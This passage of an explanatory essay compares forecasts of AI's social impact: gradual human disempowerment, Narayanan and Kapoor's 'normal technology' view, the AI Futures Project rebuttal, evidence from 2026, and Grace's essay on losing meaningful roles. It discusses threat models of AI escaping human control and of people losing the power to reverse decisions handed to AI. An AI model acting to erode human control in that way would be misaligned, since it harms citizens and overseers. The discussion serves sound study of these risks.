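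Another objection is that people will have time to respond to a gradual problem, and AI to help them. But in the tax example, workers lose the power to strike as fast as they come to need it. If a country waits for clear proof of the problem, its citizens may no longer be able to make anyone act on it.

The critic also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, so a well-aligned AI might look after their interests better than they would. Much depends on whether people could take the decisions back if they disliked the results.

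Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains instead that people in these scenarios hardly resist, and that the feedback loops all make matters worse rather than slowing the process down. He compares the effect of expectations to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly believe that a bank is failing withdraw their money and make it fail. Fear of superintelligence might likewise cause political upheaval before superintelligence exists. He calls such an upheaval a "social singularity".

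The 2026 campaigns against data centres, which began before AI had caused much unemployment, are a small example of the resistance Jedlička has in mind. He is probably right that people will resist becoming powerless, but they might fail. Duvenaud's forecast already includes resistance, which leads governments to restrict people's freedom.

### AI as normal technology

Altman and the Kulveit group both assume that AI will become able to do most of what people do and will soon be used that way in the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) dispute the timing. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they still allow for AI having large effects. They reject the idea of AI as a separate species that might escape human control.

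The forum post *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* points out that Narayanan expects AI to automate a broad range of tasks and a growing part of many occupations. He and his coauthor, Sayash Kapoor, therefore don't share the view that little will change. They agree with many outsiders mainly about the speed of change.

Their argument depends on separating three activities. Jotwell, an online journal of scholarly reviews, illustrates them with an example from law. Training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool with it is innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Progress in the laboratory can be very fast while diffusion takes decades.

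Narayanan and Kapoor say diffusion is slow partly because mistakes can be dangerous. They looked at about 50 uses of software to predict what individuals will do, in areas such as criminal justice and insurance, and found that most still relied on statistical methods that were decades old. A tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Results like that give regulators and hospital managers good reason to be careful.

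Learning can also be slow outside the laboratory. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than twenty years because each version had to be safe enough for the road before it could collect the data to train the next. Learning about medicine and society often requires experiments on people, which societies limit for good reasons.

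This view allows for large social changes, but not sudden ones. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what will come after the world they describe. They compare themselves to people at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. Industrialisation moved most people off the land and changed who held power, so the comparison offers limited comfort. The theory of gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on rapid change either. Even if AI took fifty years to replace workers, governments could still eventually stop needing them.

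### The case that AI will spread fast

The fullest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. It argues that they looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest ones will determine how quickly AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but doctors can open a chatbot on their phones. The reply cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

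These figures measure how quickly people try AI, not how much it has changed their work. A doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan still sees the same patients in the same hospital. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point about an earlier survey, which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

The AI Futures Project has a better argument, which is that the first organizations to adopt AI matter most. In its scenario, these are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and most of the economy is secondary. AI companies face little regulation and know how to use their own products. If they use AI to build much better AI, the new AI might be good enough to overcome the obstacles that slow everyone else, for instance by designing better robots or helping officials work through bureaucracy faster.

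The reply also questions whether self-driving cars reveal a natural speed limit, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. One reader objected that teenagers start with inborn abilities, perhaps the same ones that help them walk. A member of the group answered in the comments that a future AI could similarly carry over skills from earlier tasks.

Other critics have been less persuasive. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that people like Narayanan and Kapoor's essay mainly because they want it to be true. That may be so, but their reasons for liking a forecast don't make it wrong, as Yudkowsky told those who called the Singularity an escapist fantasy. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) makes a more useful objection, that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. The engineers who installed electric motors knew what a motor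 would do, whereas AI companies keep discovering what their models can do after building them.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows

So far AI has had no large effect on employment or growth, in line with Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions. But it does a fast-growing share of the research at Anthropic, in line with the AI Futures Project's predictions about AI laboratories.

The missing effect on output is not very surprising, because the expected effect is small. In the estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, using AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to people getting 25% more done in each hour they spend with AI. At that rate, the 5.7% of work hours that AI took up at the end of 2025 would raise productivity by about 1.4%. Spread over the three years after ChatGPT appeared, that is less than half a percentage point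 a year, which the economy's ordinary ups and downs could easily hide.

The rule may be out of date, since AI agents can now work for hours without anyone watching. That also makes work hours a poor measure of AI use. If a programmer spends ten minutes giving instructions and an agent then does two days of work, a survey may record only ten minutes. As more people use AI this way, output could rise quickly while the share of work hours spent using AI barely changes.

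Spending on AI suggests faster adoption than hours of use do. OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue has grown even faster than superforecasters expected. Companies don't usually spend so heavily on a tool they hardly use, though some of the money may be going to experiments they will later abandon.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. They argued that chance limits how accurate forecasts can be and that people are already near that limit. Several AI systems have since caught up with superforecasters. The prediction still stands because AI has not moved far ahead, but it is close to failing, and the AI Futures Project sees no reason why progress should stop exactly at the human level.

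The predictions each side has gotten right so far don't refute the other side. The AI Futures Project expected the laboratories to speed up before the rest of the economy, so steady employment in 2026 is roughly what it would predict too. The two sides disagree about whether the acceleration will spread beyond the laboratories within a few years.

### When a good outcome feels like an ending

These forecasts are all about institutions, but people could keep their money and votes and still lose much of what they enjoy. Grace wrote about this in a short 2023 LessWrong essay. She put the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the coming decades at perhaps 10–20%, but said that risk did not fully explain her distress. Even if everyone survived, she found it hard to imagine life not going "off the rails".

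She listed things she liked that superhuman AI might end or badly disrupt, including writing, explaining things to people, taking pride in skills, working out how to achieve something, and friendships in which people can be useful to each other. She did not trust that the replacements would be good, or that anyone could reverse the change.

Many readers of the essay disagreed. Some pointed out that people still love chess, although computers have beaten the best players for decades. Another accused her of preferring the present just because she was used to it. Someone facing the industrial revolution could have written almost the same essay, this reader argued, yet most people would rather live now than in the Middle Ages. Someone replied that people who mourned an earlier way of life were often right that it would disappear, and that this was sad even if the world improved.

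Chess is a good answer to part of Grace's worry, since people will probably go on playing, painting and learning languages for pleasure. It doesn't answer her worry about friendships, because nobody depends on how a chess player plays. A retired doctor who reassures a frightened neighbour knows that it matters whether she turns up. If everyone has a better doctor on their phone, the neighbour may still welcome her but will no longer need her.

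Grace's worry and the theory of gradual disempowerment therefore both concern what happens when people are no longer needed. Being needed gives people bargaining power, and it gives many of them a sense of purpose. Altman's belief that people will always care more about each other than about machines would address Grace's worry better than that of Kulveit and colleagues, since affection from friends does not give anyone leverage over the government.

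Her essay also shows that insiders can expect a technical success and still dread it. The commenters mostly agreed about what AI would be able to do, but one thought that the supposedly good ending, in which AI gradually takes over every human skill, was in many ways worse than sudden death. Others were eager for it, and one was willing to spend as many centuries as it took dealing with the problems of a very long life.

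### How to tell which answer is right

Narayanan and Kapoor tried to include predictions in *AI as Normal Technology* that would show whether AI was behaving like a normal technology. The three works also imply different answers to some broader questions:

| Question | Altman | *Gradual Disempowerment* | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to workers when AI does their job better and more cheaply? | They find new work, and living standards rise | Employers need fewer and fewer people for anything | Most keep their jobs for years while organisations adapt |
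| What happens after AI greatly speeds up AI research? | Everyone soon benefits from new discoveries | Competition pushes people to hand over more decisions | The economy changes much more slowly than the laboratories |
| What happens when AI pays most of a government's bills? | The government can afford generous new policies | Elections may continue, but voters have less influence | Society has had decades to prepare |

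The question about research will probably be answered first. Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about diffusion if AI keeps improving at its present speed for another five years and most offices, hospitals and factories still work much as they do now. If whole industries reorganise within a year or two of AI becoming able to do their work, that will prove them wrong, even if unemployment stays low.

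Deciding whether Altman or Kulveit's group is right will take longer. Rising incomes, cheap medical care and new benefits would fit both views, because Duvenaud also expects the early years to go well. A better test is what governments do when citizens and AI companies want different things. If voters in a country that depends on AI taxes can still raise those taxes, close a data centre or keep a human judge in court, people will have kept some real power. If every party promises these things and none can deliver them, the theory of gradual disempowerment will look much stronger, even if everyone is living well.
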